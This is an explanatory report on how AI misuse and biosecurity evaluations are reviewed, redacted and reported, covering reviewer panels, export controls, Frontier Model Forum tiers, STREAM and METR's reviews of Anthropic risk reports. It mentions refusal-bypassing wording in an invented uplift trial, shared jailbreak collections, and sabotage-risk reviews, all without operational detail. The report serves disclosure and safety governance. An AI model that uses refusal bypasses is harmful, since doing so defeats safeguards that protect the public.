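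| Rule | Hazardous items that slip through | Harmless items lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three reviewers flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |

In a batch of 1,000 questions with 100 hazardous ones, the one-flag rule would let about one hazardous question through and discard about 128 harmless ones. The majority rule would let about ten hazardous questions through and discard six or seven harmless ones. The one-flag rule suits a question set better than a paper with one central finding, because a single objection to that finding could remove the reason for publishing the paper. The discarded harmless questions also tend to be the ones closest to the boundary between harmless and hazardous, which a proxy set needs most.

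The 0.8% figure is too low because real reviewers aren't independent. They have often had the same training, read the same papers and worked from the same threat model, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose 10% of the hazardous items look harmless to everyone on the panel, perhaps because the danger lies in some chemistry and all three reviewers are biologists. To catch 80% overall, each reviewer must catch about 89% of the rest. Together they would miss 10.1% of the hazardous items, more than twelve times the original estimate. Adding a chemist to the panel might reduce that share, whereas adding a fourth biologist would hardly change it.

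Reviewers also influence each other, so researchers should collect their flags before any discussion. They can then estimate how much the panel missed by planting a few items that other specialists have already judged hazardous and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by comparing two reviewers' lists. If one correctly flags 40 items, the other flags 36, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48. Together they found 46, so about two remain. This estimate will be too low if the reviewers have the same blind spots, because their lists will overlap too much.

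### When reviewers disagree

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, whose report with Microsoft stayed in review until its most cautious readers were satisfied, explained at the National Academies workshop why such disputes are hard to settle. Nobody could make the proteins in the report to find out whether they worked as weapons, so no experiment could test the reviewers' opinions. His team started with a method for rating software vulnerabilities, which helped but didn't capture the risks of biological design tools. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary, agreed categories of information hazard, and a structured way to argue about them so that people "don't talk past each other".

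Nick Sofroniew said EvolutionaryScale's outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and to answer set questions, such as whether the model lowered barriers to misuse and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The narrower questions may explain the agreement, but the company also chose the reviewers, and a protein model with the viral data removed may have been an easier case. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run some risky experiments under strict controls, which would at least give reviewers facts to base their arguments on.

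In Atanda and colleagues' procedure, managers make the final decision and the board only advises them. This suits a research institute better than an AI developer, whose managers have a commercial interest in the result. A developer could give the decision to someone with no stake in the model's release and set the rule for resolving disagreements before the review begins. Reviewers should be able to remove a hazardous detail but not change a conclusion. The published paper can state how many reviewers objected and whether the researchers overruled anyone without disclosing anything dangerous.

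### The 2022 drug-discovery paper

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how drug-design software could be misused. The company had never considered the question. Its scientists changed a program that normally looks for medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in the training data.

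According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the scientists wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided not to narrow down their list of substances or test any of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told the magazine that this was exactly the right decision because they had already shown that the threat was possible.

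A short 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins, chief executive of the company behind the study, adds in later slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez had approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more than the scientists had. Publication took five months, and the journal mistakenly released the paper before telling its authors.

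The journal's two reviewers, a specialist in computer-aided drug design and an AI ethicist, could check the claims against details that readers never saw. Spiez supplied knowledge of weapons. Its approval wasn't fully independent, because one of the paper's four authors worked there, though he contributed in a personal capacity.

Cutting details could not remove the main hazard, the idea that ordinary drug-design software could be used for this purpose. The paper was meant to spread that idea as a warning, and it did, through newspapers, broadcasters and a White House briefing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that the work didn't show a practical route to a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article on cancer drugs, similarly says that the paper demonstrated how easily someone could redirect the software,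 but not that any particular molecule was toxic. Readers could judge that narrower claim without the missing details, so withholding them took little away from the paper.

The main weakness was that nobody reviewed the project until the list of 40,000 molecules existed. In his slides, Ekins asks whether the work should have happened at all and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting.

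### Nuclear testing with government staff

Nuclear weapons are a special case because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Reviewers may not be allowed to explain their objections, and a private company can't tell by itself whether a model's answer reveals a secret. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) lists the sensitivity of nuclear information among the reasons developers remain unsure which safeguards to build, but it also says that physical barriers and established security rules reduce the risk.

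Anthropic let the government do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

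After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for nuclear conversations, which it announced in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

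The program caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures are consistent only if roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so the perfect score on harmless prompts is based on a fairly small number of them. In real use, the program flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a later step that reviewed several conversations together cleared them.

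Anthropic's announcement gives these results without the list or the prompts. Readers have to trust two organisations that worked together, but the NNSA at least checked the labels itself and had information the company didn't. The arrangement would also be useful in biology and chemistry, wherever a government laboratory can recommend removing a passage but can't explain why.

### Export controls on technical information

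Export-control law applies to information as well as goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover the technology needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, which include some pathogens, toxins, chemicals and laboratory equipment. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about weapons. Sending such information abroad counts as an export, as does sharing it with a foreign colleague inside the country. A researcher may therefore need a licence to share a file with a reviewer.

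Both sets of rules exempt published information. Under the Commerce rules, information counts as published if anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. The exemption also covers a manuscript sent to a journal's editors and reviewers, if the authors intend to make it public. Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and are free to share, is also exempt. The State Department's exemption for fundamental research covers only accredited American universities and colleges, so an AI company can't rely on it.

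Because the export-control exemption depends on openness, withholding information can mean that a team needs a licence it would not have needed if it had published. For example, a team that publishes only a summary and sends the full methods to specialists under a confidentiality agreement may need a licence if the methods include controlled technology and one of the specialists is a foreign national. A funder's power to block publication can also end the exemption for fundamental research, though a short check for patents or the funder's confidential data does not.

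Lawyers should review the plan for distributing any withheld material as well as the paper. Atanda and colleagues' longer form includes questions on export control, and researchers can answer "I don't know", leaving managers to follow up. Export rules differ between countries, and the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get a licence for his bird flu manuscript. Legal permission is also little evidence that a paper is safe to publish, because the published-information exemption covers harmful papers as well as harmless ones.

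### Screening by preprint servers, journals and conferences

The people who run a journal, conference or preprint server are the last who can stop a hazardous paper from being published, but few of them check closely for weapons-relevant content.

Preprint servers check submissions quickly. BioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens for material that might pose a biosecurity risk, but Sharma and colleagues observe that this screening favours speed over the detailed assessment a journal might make. Moderators at arXiv, where most AI research appears, check that a paper is scholarly and in the right category, but this is not a security review.

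Journals have more time, and some ask about dual-use risks. Sharma and colleagues describe a reporting checklist that several journals tried between 2017 and 2019. Authors could use a free-text box to describe any oversight of dual-use research, but the checklist had no question about how the risks had been assessed, and authors filled it in only when they were ready to publish. They add that policies at journals and at bioRxiv have not changed meaningfully since generative AI arrived. Authors who expect difficulties at a strict journal can also post the paper elsewhere.

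Machine-learning conferences treat misuse as one of many ethical issues. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The referral usually comes too late to keep information private, because authors often post a preprint around the time they submit.

Sharma and colleagues propose improvements that would be easy to make. Preprint servers could let authors tick a box to declare dual-use content, and journals could publish abstracts openly while limiting detailed methods to researchers who identify themselves. Those who ticked the box would mostly be honest authors who had already considered the risk, but it might prompt others to consider it for the first time.

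### The argument that it is already public

When a reviewer asks authors to remove information, they often reply that it is already public. Sharma and colleagues' survey is the largest attempt so far to measure how much dual-use knowledge appears in biology preprints. They collected 52,713 preprints that bioRxiv posted in 2024 and 2025, and used a keyword search to find 2,361 that contained terms from official lists of concern. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these against 17 criteria, and 232 reached the threshold on at least one.

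The 23.2% figure describes papers that already contained worrying keywords. If the other 1,361 are similar, and the keyword search missed nothing, about 1% of all the preprints would reach the threshold. This estimate also depends heavily on which AI model scores the papers. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19 out of 5, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's repeated scores didn't meet the usual standard for reliable agreement on any criterion, and specialists didn't check the results on any large scale. The paper also names some criteria inconsistently, so its figures for individual criteria need care.

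The survey still supports a modest version of the authors' reply. Dual-use knowledge appears in open titles and abstracts, and cutting a well-known fact from an AI misuse study won't make it secret. Sharma and colleagues don't claim the flagged papers are dangerous, and they didn't test whether anyone could use them.

Atanda and colleagues point to al-Qaeda, whose deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications. The group used what it found there to build a basic laboratory. Atanda and colleagues take this as evidence that open publication can give an attacker both motivation and a plan. The group never carried out the large-scale attack it aimed for, so the case is also evidence that published methods weren't enough.

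Both sides treat information as either public or not, which overlooks attention hazards. An AI misuse study can create one even if every fact in it comes from a textbook, because its authors have tested which facts matter. If a model's answer only repeats a standard reference book, reviewers can let the authors say so without printing the answer or naming the book.

Sharma and colleagues' survey of dual-use papers creates the same problem. They write that they are releasing their prompts, scoring rules and annotated data so that others can check the work. Scores attached to individual papers would let a reader sort the literature by how worrying it looks, which makes the collection more sensitive than any abstract in it. Their impact statement mentions that the tools might help someone spy on scientists or suppress legitimate research, but not that the scores might help someone find the most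 worrying papers.

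## Deciding who may see which results

Reviewers often find a passage, such as the prompt that exposed a weakness, that is too sensitive to publish but that someone outside the team needs to read. Researchers therefore have to decide who may read each part of a study, and give everyone else some reason to trust the parts they can't see.

### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum published its reporting tiers for biological evaluations in March 2025, after discussions with experts and among its member companies. The default is to share information with a wider group only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard. Tier 1 is the public. Tier 2 is a trusted network, which can include government agencies, known researchers, other developers, important suppliers and organisations that run exchanges between them. Tier 3 is the few people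 or organisations that must act on a finding, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

The Forum sorts 18 items into these tiers and marks eight whose tier may change with the results.

| Tier | Item | What the Forum advises | Depends on results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it without revealing a sensitive threat model | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and the sub-field only in general terms | No |
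| Public | Methods in outline | Identify the kind of study, and give one example question for a benchmark | No |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
| Public | Participants | Describe their biology training and experience with the AI system | No |
| Public | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to an especially vulnerable one | Yes |
| Public | Example tasks | Print harmless ones, and explain that they are low-risk | Yes |
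| Public | Analysis methods | Explain the calculations well enough for readers to criticise them | Yes |
| Public | Main findings | Give scores, the human comparison and the general level of risk | Yes |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
| Public | Limitations | Discuss statistical power, bias and how far the result generalises | No |
| Trusted network | Full threat models | Share them less widely as the threat becomes more severe | Yes |
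| Trusted network | Methods in depth | Include sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| Trusted network | Detailed analysis | Explain what proxy results imply about real harm | Yes |
| Trusted network | Model enhancements | Describe what evaluators did to raise performance | Yes |
| Private | Specific model weaknesses | Tell those who can act, and others after a repair or a set period | Yes |
| Private | Training data | Keep it private, though developers may announce what they left out | No |
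| Private | Private datasets | Share them with developers, evaluators or security agencies that need them | No |

The table has no row for the most hazardous products of an uplift study, the participants' plans and conversations. "Private datasets" is the closest match, but the Forum seems to have had question sets in mind, and its footnote lets evaluators share some of those with the trusted network. A team that collects attack plans should write its own, stricter rule for them.

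The last column also understates how much the results matter. In footnotes, the Forum allows a team with worrying results to keep the sub-field private and to describe the participants only in general terms. With these two included, the results matter for ten of the 18 items.

The Forum called the scheme preliminary and expected to revise it. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no later edition on 10 September 2026.

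### Results that change the tier

A summary is usually safe to publish, but one that confirms a new biological threat or an exploitable weakness may not be. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to look at the outcome before they decide on the tier.

The Forum's advice on naming models shows how hard this is to apply. It recommends naming a model that is already public, even if the results are sensitive, because outside security experts can help reduce the danger. But it also recommends withholding the name of any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a public model with such a weakness. The better choice probably depends on whether the developer can still fix the weakness. If so, a short delay in naming the model gives the developer time to do so. If other people already have copies, they may need a warning.

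Some of the experts the Forum consulted argued that readers deserve more detail, in every category, when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The experts reasoned that an evaluator who has found no dangerous ability has less to withhold, and that outsiders need the detail to check a claim on which a release may depend. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

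The argument that there is less to hide holds only if the finding is correct. If a trial was too small or the evaluators didn't draw out the model's full ability, the model may be dangerous, and the detailed methods would then describe how to use it. The participants' attack plans are hazardous whether or not the model made a difference. The extra detail should therefore cover the design, the statistics and the effort to draw out the model's ability, and access to the plans should not change.

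Under this rule, the team publishes reassuring results in full but only outlines alarming ones. A developer protecting its reputation would make the same choice, which is another reason to settle the publication plan before the trial starts and to let an outsider read what the team withholds.

### One invented trial with two outcomes

Suppose a developer recruits 200 people without biology training and gives them two days to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. Half can use an unreleased model and the web, and the other half can use only the web. Specialists who don't know which participants had the model judge whether each plan is workable. The developer's full threat model records which step of a real attack the procedure stands for and why that step is difficult.

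In one version of the trial, 12 people in the AI group and 11 in the web group produce a workable plan. In the other version, the figures are 30 and 11. The logs show that most of the extra successes came from one kind of advice, which some participants got by using a wording that bypassed the model's refusals.

| Part of the study | 12% against 11% | 30% against 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Question, field, participants | Public | Public, with the sub-field left vague |
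| Name of the model | Public | Withheld until the developer has repaired it |
| Sample task | Public | Public, unless it shows where the model helped |
| Success rates | Public, with the margin of error | Public in general terms, and in full after the repair |
| Results for each stage | Public, if the developer claims the model is safe | Trusted network |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Public in some detail | Hours of work public, the rest for the trusted network |
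| Full threat model | Trusted network | A few members of that network, or private |
| Wording that got past refusals | Private, if anyone found one | Developer at once, others after the repair or a set period |
| Plans and conversations | Private | Private |

These choices follow the Forum's scheme, with some judgement where it gives a range or says nothing. The requirements in the "no difference" column may be stricter than a developer expects. The gap of one percentage point has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, so the model could have lowered the success rate by as much as eight points or raised it by as much as ten. A ten-point rise would nearly double the web group's rate. A report that announced "no uplift" without the margin would mislead its readers. Cutting the margin to three points would take roughly 870 people in each group.

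With a gap of 19 points and a margin of error of about 11, the true effect probably lies between eight and 30 points. The Forum would allow the developer to publish only an overall level of risk. That seems too little, because readers can't judge from a label such as "high" whether the developer's response was adequate, and the two success rates concern a harmless procedure and would give an attacker almost no help. The stage at which the model helped is far more sensitive, because an attacker who knew it would know which question to ask.

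### The companies' private channel

The trusted tier works only if someone runs a secure channel, as the flu researchers learned in 2012. The Forum set one up in the same month as its tiers, when its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six companies have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

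Companies in the Forum may share three kinds of information: weaknesses, including ways past a model's safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. A company that receives such information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing evaluations or improving safeguards. The Forum also added legal protections, because competitors who share information risk breaking antitrust law and losing trade secrets.

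In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the details of how the agreement worked in practice were unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, gives some of these details. The members have exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). They have also used the exchange to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use requests. The Frontier Model Forum reported in May that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not said how many reports were shared or given an example of a fix, so the evidence that the channel works consists of the companies' own statements.

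The channel is also much narrower than the trusted network in the Forum's tiers. It doesn't yet include governments or universities, although the Forum is exploring exchanges with government and plans a trial with other AI companies. A university team that found a dangerous weakness would have to contact the developer directly or a government institute.

The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from incident reporting, the formal notice that a company must give the authorities after certain events. It argues that companies will share fewer early warnings if each one might trigger a legal duty. That is plausible, and the Forum's model, aviation, has faced similar problems. The separation also suits the companies, because warnings that stay inside the channel go to their competitors without reaching regulators.

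### STREAM and its 28 criteria

The Forum's tiers leave a lot of discretion over how much a public report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), proposed a more exact standard for one kind of test, the chemical or biological benchmark in a developer's system card. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

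| Group | Criteria | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, which scores would count as evidence, a sample item |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, how people or programs graded |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, safeguards switched on, steps taken to draw out the model's ability |
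| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was none |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusion, what would disprove it, time allowed before release, disagreements |

Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison group has to meet 20, and a written test graded by people has to meet 23. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

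McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives the experts' average score but the system card leaves it out, the card loses the points. Although this seems strict, readers can't otherwise be sure which figure applies, because several test sets now exist in different versions.

The standard measures only reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using a score to decide whether a model is safe. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards against it.

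### The sample item with redactions

STREAM requires at least one test question with an answer, because readers can often judge a test's difficulty and relevance better from a single question than from a paragraph of description. Developers may black out most of a sensitive question. For full marks, they must also explain whether the sample is typical of the test.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a redacted test question and answer. They hide the pathogen, the trait that the question is about and the entire procedure in the answer. A short label marks each gap, and the labels for the protocol steps and containment procedures also give the number of items removed and their approximate length in words. They also state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can tell that the test demands a long, specialised answer without learning anything that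 would help them produce one.

The visible part of a redacted question still shows what kind of request worries the developer, and its structure may let a specialist guess some of the gaps. A developer with a choice of questions should publish a redacted one from a less sensitive subject instead of a redacted version of the most alarming one. It can describe the difference in difficulty in a sentence, which STREAM already asks for.

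### Attestation

McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct marks from a developer's report for omitting information that would be dangerous to publish, provided an outsider has seen it. The report must confirm that the developer gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the independent party must provide a statement about it, called an attestation. A developer may use an attestation wherever it reasonably believes that publishing something would harm the public. McCaslin and colleagues expect developers to need attestations most for the methods used to draw out a model's ability, because the best proof of thorough work there may be a list of techniques for defeating safeguards.

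The rule is valuable because it penalizes complete secrecy. A developer that withholds a sample item and its elicitation methods from everyone gets the same marks as one that forgot to include them. The rule also lets cautious reviewers send a passage to an outsider instead of deleting it, and so keep the claim that rests on it.

An attestation's usefulness depends on its wording. "We shared our methods with an external expert" shows only that an expert received the methods. A useful statement identifies the person or organisation that read the material, what they read, how long they had, and whether they think the hidden details support the published claim. It also discloses who paid them and whether the developer could block or edit the statement, and little of this information is sensitive.

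An attestation also can't replace repetition by other scientists. In the botulinum case, other laboratories found the mistake only when they worked with the organism. Someone who reads a developer's account of an uplift trial can spot a bad design but will rarely notice an error in how the staff scored the plans, which an outsider might find by regrading 30 of them.

### Where the tiers and STREAM disagree

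Both schemes call for a general account of the test, the human comparison and the limitations. Their approaches to threat models are also similar, as STREAM calls for the type of attacker, the general route and the ability that would help the attacker, which fits the Forum's preference for keeping fully specified scenarios private.

The Forum and STREAM differ more over model enhancements. The Forum would keep all but a broad outline within the trusted network. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, wants the public report to list the prompting methods, tools and extra training used for each test, and gives full marks only for a high degree of detail or an attestation. STREAM's position is stronger when a developer claims that a model is safe, because weak elicitation is one of the easiest ways to get a low score on a test. A developer can satisfy both by publishing the general list and having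 an outsider examine the rest.

STREAM requires a report to give the exact model version and state whether the public received that version, while the Forum would sometimes hide the model's name. This conflict arises mainly for outside researchers who test several companies' models, because a system card is about a known model.

The largest gap is in uplift studies. The Forum advises evaluators to keep their in-depth methods within trusted networks or entirely private. STREAM's first version doesn't resolve this, because it covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. But McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the drawback of secrecy with a trial from Anthropic's Claude 4 report that measured how much AI helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. They think such trials can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

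Researchers outside the companies have mostly not followed the Forum's advice. Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos team both published their methods in detail. Their tasks were harmless, so the advice seems too broad for that kind of study. It makes more sense for trials in which people plan a real attack, because the instructions to participants contain the threat model. Even for such a trial, Gupta and colleagues published their group sizes, grading scale and instructions to graders, but not the scenarios. Evaluators could likewise restrict only the scenario and publish the rest of the procedure.

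### Controlled access to a paper's data

Scientists can also let other researchers apply for access to data, an option between publishing the data and giving them only to a reviewer. *Science* agreed to this for an October 2025 paper on AI protein design and DNA order screening, from the same project whose long review James Diggans described.

The Microsoft-led team placed its sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. The team sorted the material into levels by hazard, and approved applicants receive only the level their work requires, after signing an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted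 organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment helps to pay for the arrangement.

This solves several problems that made redaction of the bird flu papers fail. The team had a custodian and a procedure before the paper appeared. Demand for the screening data was also easier to handle, because its main users are companies that make DNA and researchers who study screening.

The arrangement still relies on the committee's judgement of strangers, and the committee can't retrieve a copied file even if the recipient signed an agreement. A custodian could make its decisions easier to trust by publishing how many requests it received and refused.

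AI misuse researchers could use a similar custodian for held-out questions, graders' notes or conversations with a model. They would have to arrange it early, because participants need to consent to strangers reading their conversations, and a team that promised to destroy its logs can't share them later. Attack plans are poorly suited to access by application, because few researchers need to read them, and someone who wants to check the grading can do so at the institution that holds them.

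### What the law allows developers to black out

California and the European Union have rules on what the largest AI developers must publish about severe risks, and New York has passed a law that takes effect in January 2027. All three let developers withhold some text, but they differ on who has a right to see it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

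The law therefore lets a developer remove the same page for public safety or for commercial advantage, and the published justification is the reader's only indication of which reason applies. The developer doesn't have to show the original to an outsider, although the summary must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in the assessment. The five-year rule mostly helps investigators after something has gone wrong.

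New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version allowed redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and information that other laws restrict, but it gave state officials access to the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers should work from the amended text, because summaries of the original bill still circulate.

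Signing the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories send a full model report to the European Commission's AI Office. Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, they also publish a summary, which may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore sees material that the public doesn't. This is closer to STREAM's attestation than California's rule, except that the AI Office doesn't have to publish its conclusions.

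None of these rules covers a university team that runs an uplift study on someone else's model. Such a team could still follow the Californian practice of stating the reason for each cut, which takes only a few words and helps both reviewers and readers.

### How outside reviewers have handled redactions

METR has read unredacted risk reports and published its opinion of the redactions. In the first such review, of an Anthropic report in October 2025, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. These reviews concern the risk that an AI system sabotages its users or dangerously speeds up research. They don't cover weapons, but the same procedure would work for a misuse study.

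METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, and METR considered four questions about the redactions:

- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Are the reasons it gave for each cut correct?
- Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Does any of the missing information bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

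Anthropic had removed five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and would have labelled the safety redaction "public safety and operational security". It thought that publishing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, though part of one passage could have been published with little harm. None of this changed METR's conclusions much. This review is more useful to readers of the public report than an assurance that an expert has seen everything, because it assesses separately whether the labels were accurate and whether the missing text mattered.

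METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model had changed from its predecessor. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR disclosed all of this and said it hopes to limit future checks to redactions. It was allowed throughout to reveal that a review was under way. This gives some protection against a veto, because outsiders would notice if the review never appeared.

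Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones from the review. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the one that covers the original report. Publishing both keeps a record of the objections that METR removed.

In May 2026, METR published a review of another Anthropic report that had no marked redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report still relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

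The most telling error was in a sentence about the survey that had not been redacted. Anthropic had asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A correct summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

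METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish this, and relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without signs of trouble. An attestation reporting only that METR agreed would have concealed this. The same could happen with misuse studies, so an outside reviewer of an uplift trial should state separately whether the claim seems true and whether the trial shows it.

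A report that covers several companies can have less room to explain each redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR states in one sentence at the top that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. It says it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

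This kind of outside review is still largely voluntary for companies. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report without one, according to the blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has the authority to request a review but had not done so. METR didn't review the chemical and biological weapons sections of the report it assessed in May, and it acknowledges that it lacks expertise in CBRN and cybersecurity. A developer that redacts a weapons study needs a reader who has that expertise and, for nuclear subjects, a security clearance.

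## Writing a summary-only report

A summary-only report gives a study's design and aggregate results but withholds the tasks, transcripts and participants' plans. Most people who read about a weapons-related AI study see only this kind of report. Developers and research institutes have reported biological and chemical findings this way since at least 2024. Careful readers can learn a good deal from some of these reports, but others omit harmless facts, such as the highest possible score, without which the published numbers mean little.

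### Two trials from January 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND had 36 people, in teams of three, plan a biological attack on paper. Each person worked for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which the report calls A and B. Specialists found serious flaws in the plans. Teams with model A did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with model B did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

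The RAND participants used versions of the models that sometimes refused to help. The result is therefore about what customers could get from two products at the time, and is weak evidence about what information the models contained. Because RAND didn't name the products, readers couldn't tell when a new version had made the result obsolete.

In the same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with AI access used a research version that refused less often than the public one. Graders marked the answers out of 10. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher,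 but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pannu and colleagues reported that OpenAI kept the tasks private, partly because of information hazards.

Readers can use those four numbers for a rough check without learning anything sensitive. Suppose the scores had a standard deviation of two points, so that a typical biologist scored about two points above or below the average. With 25 biologists in each half, the standard error of the difference would be √(4/25 + 4/25), or about 0.57, and the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 points. The accuracy result would then be consistent with a true gain of almost two points out of ten or with a small loss.

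### A threshold that readers couldn't decode

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. The trial tested whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

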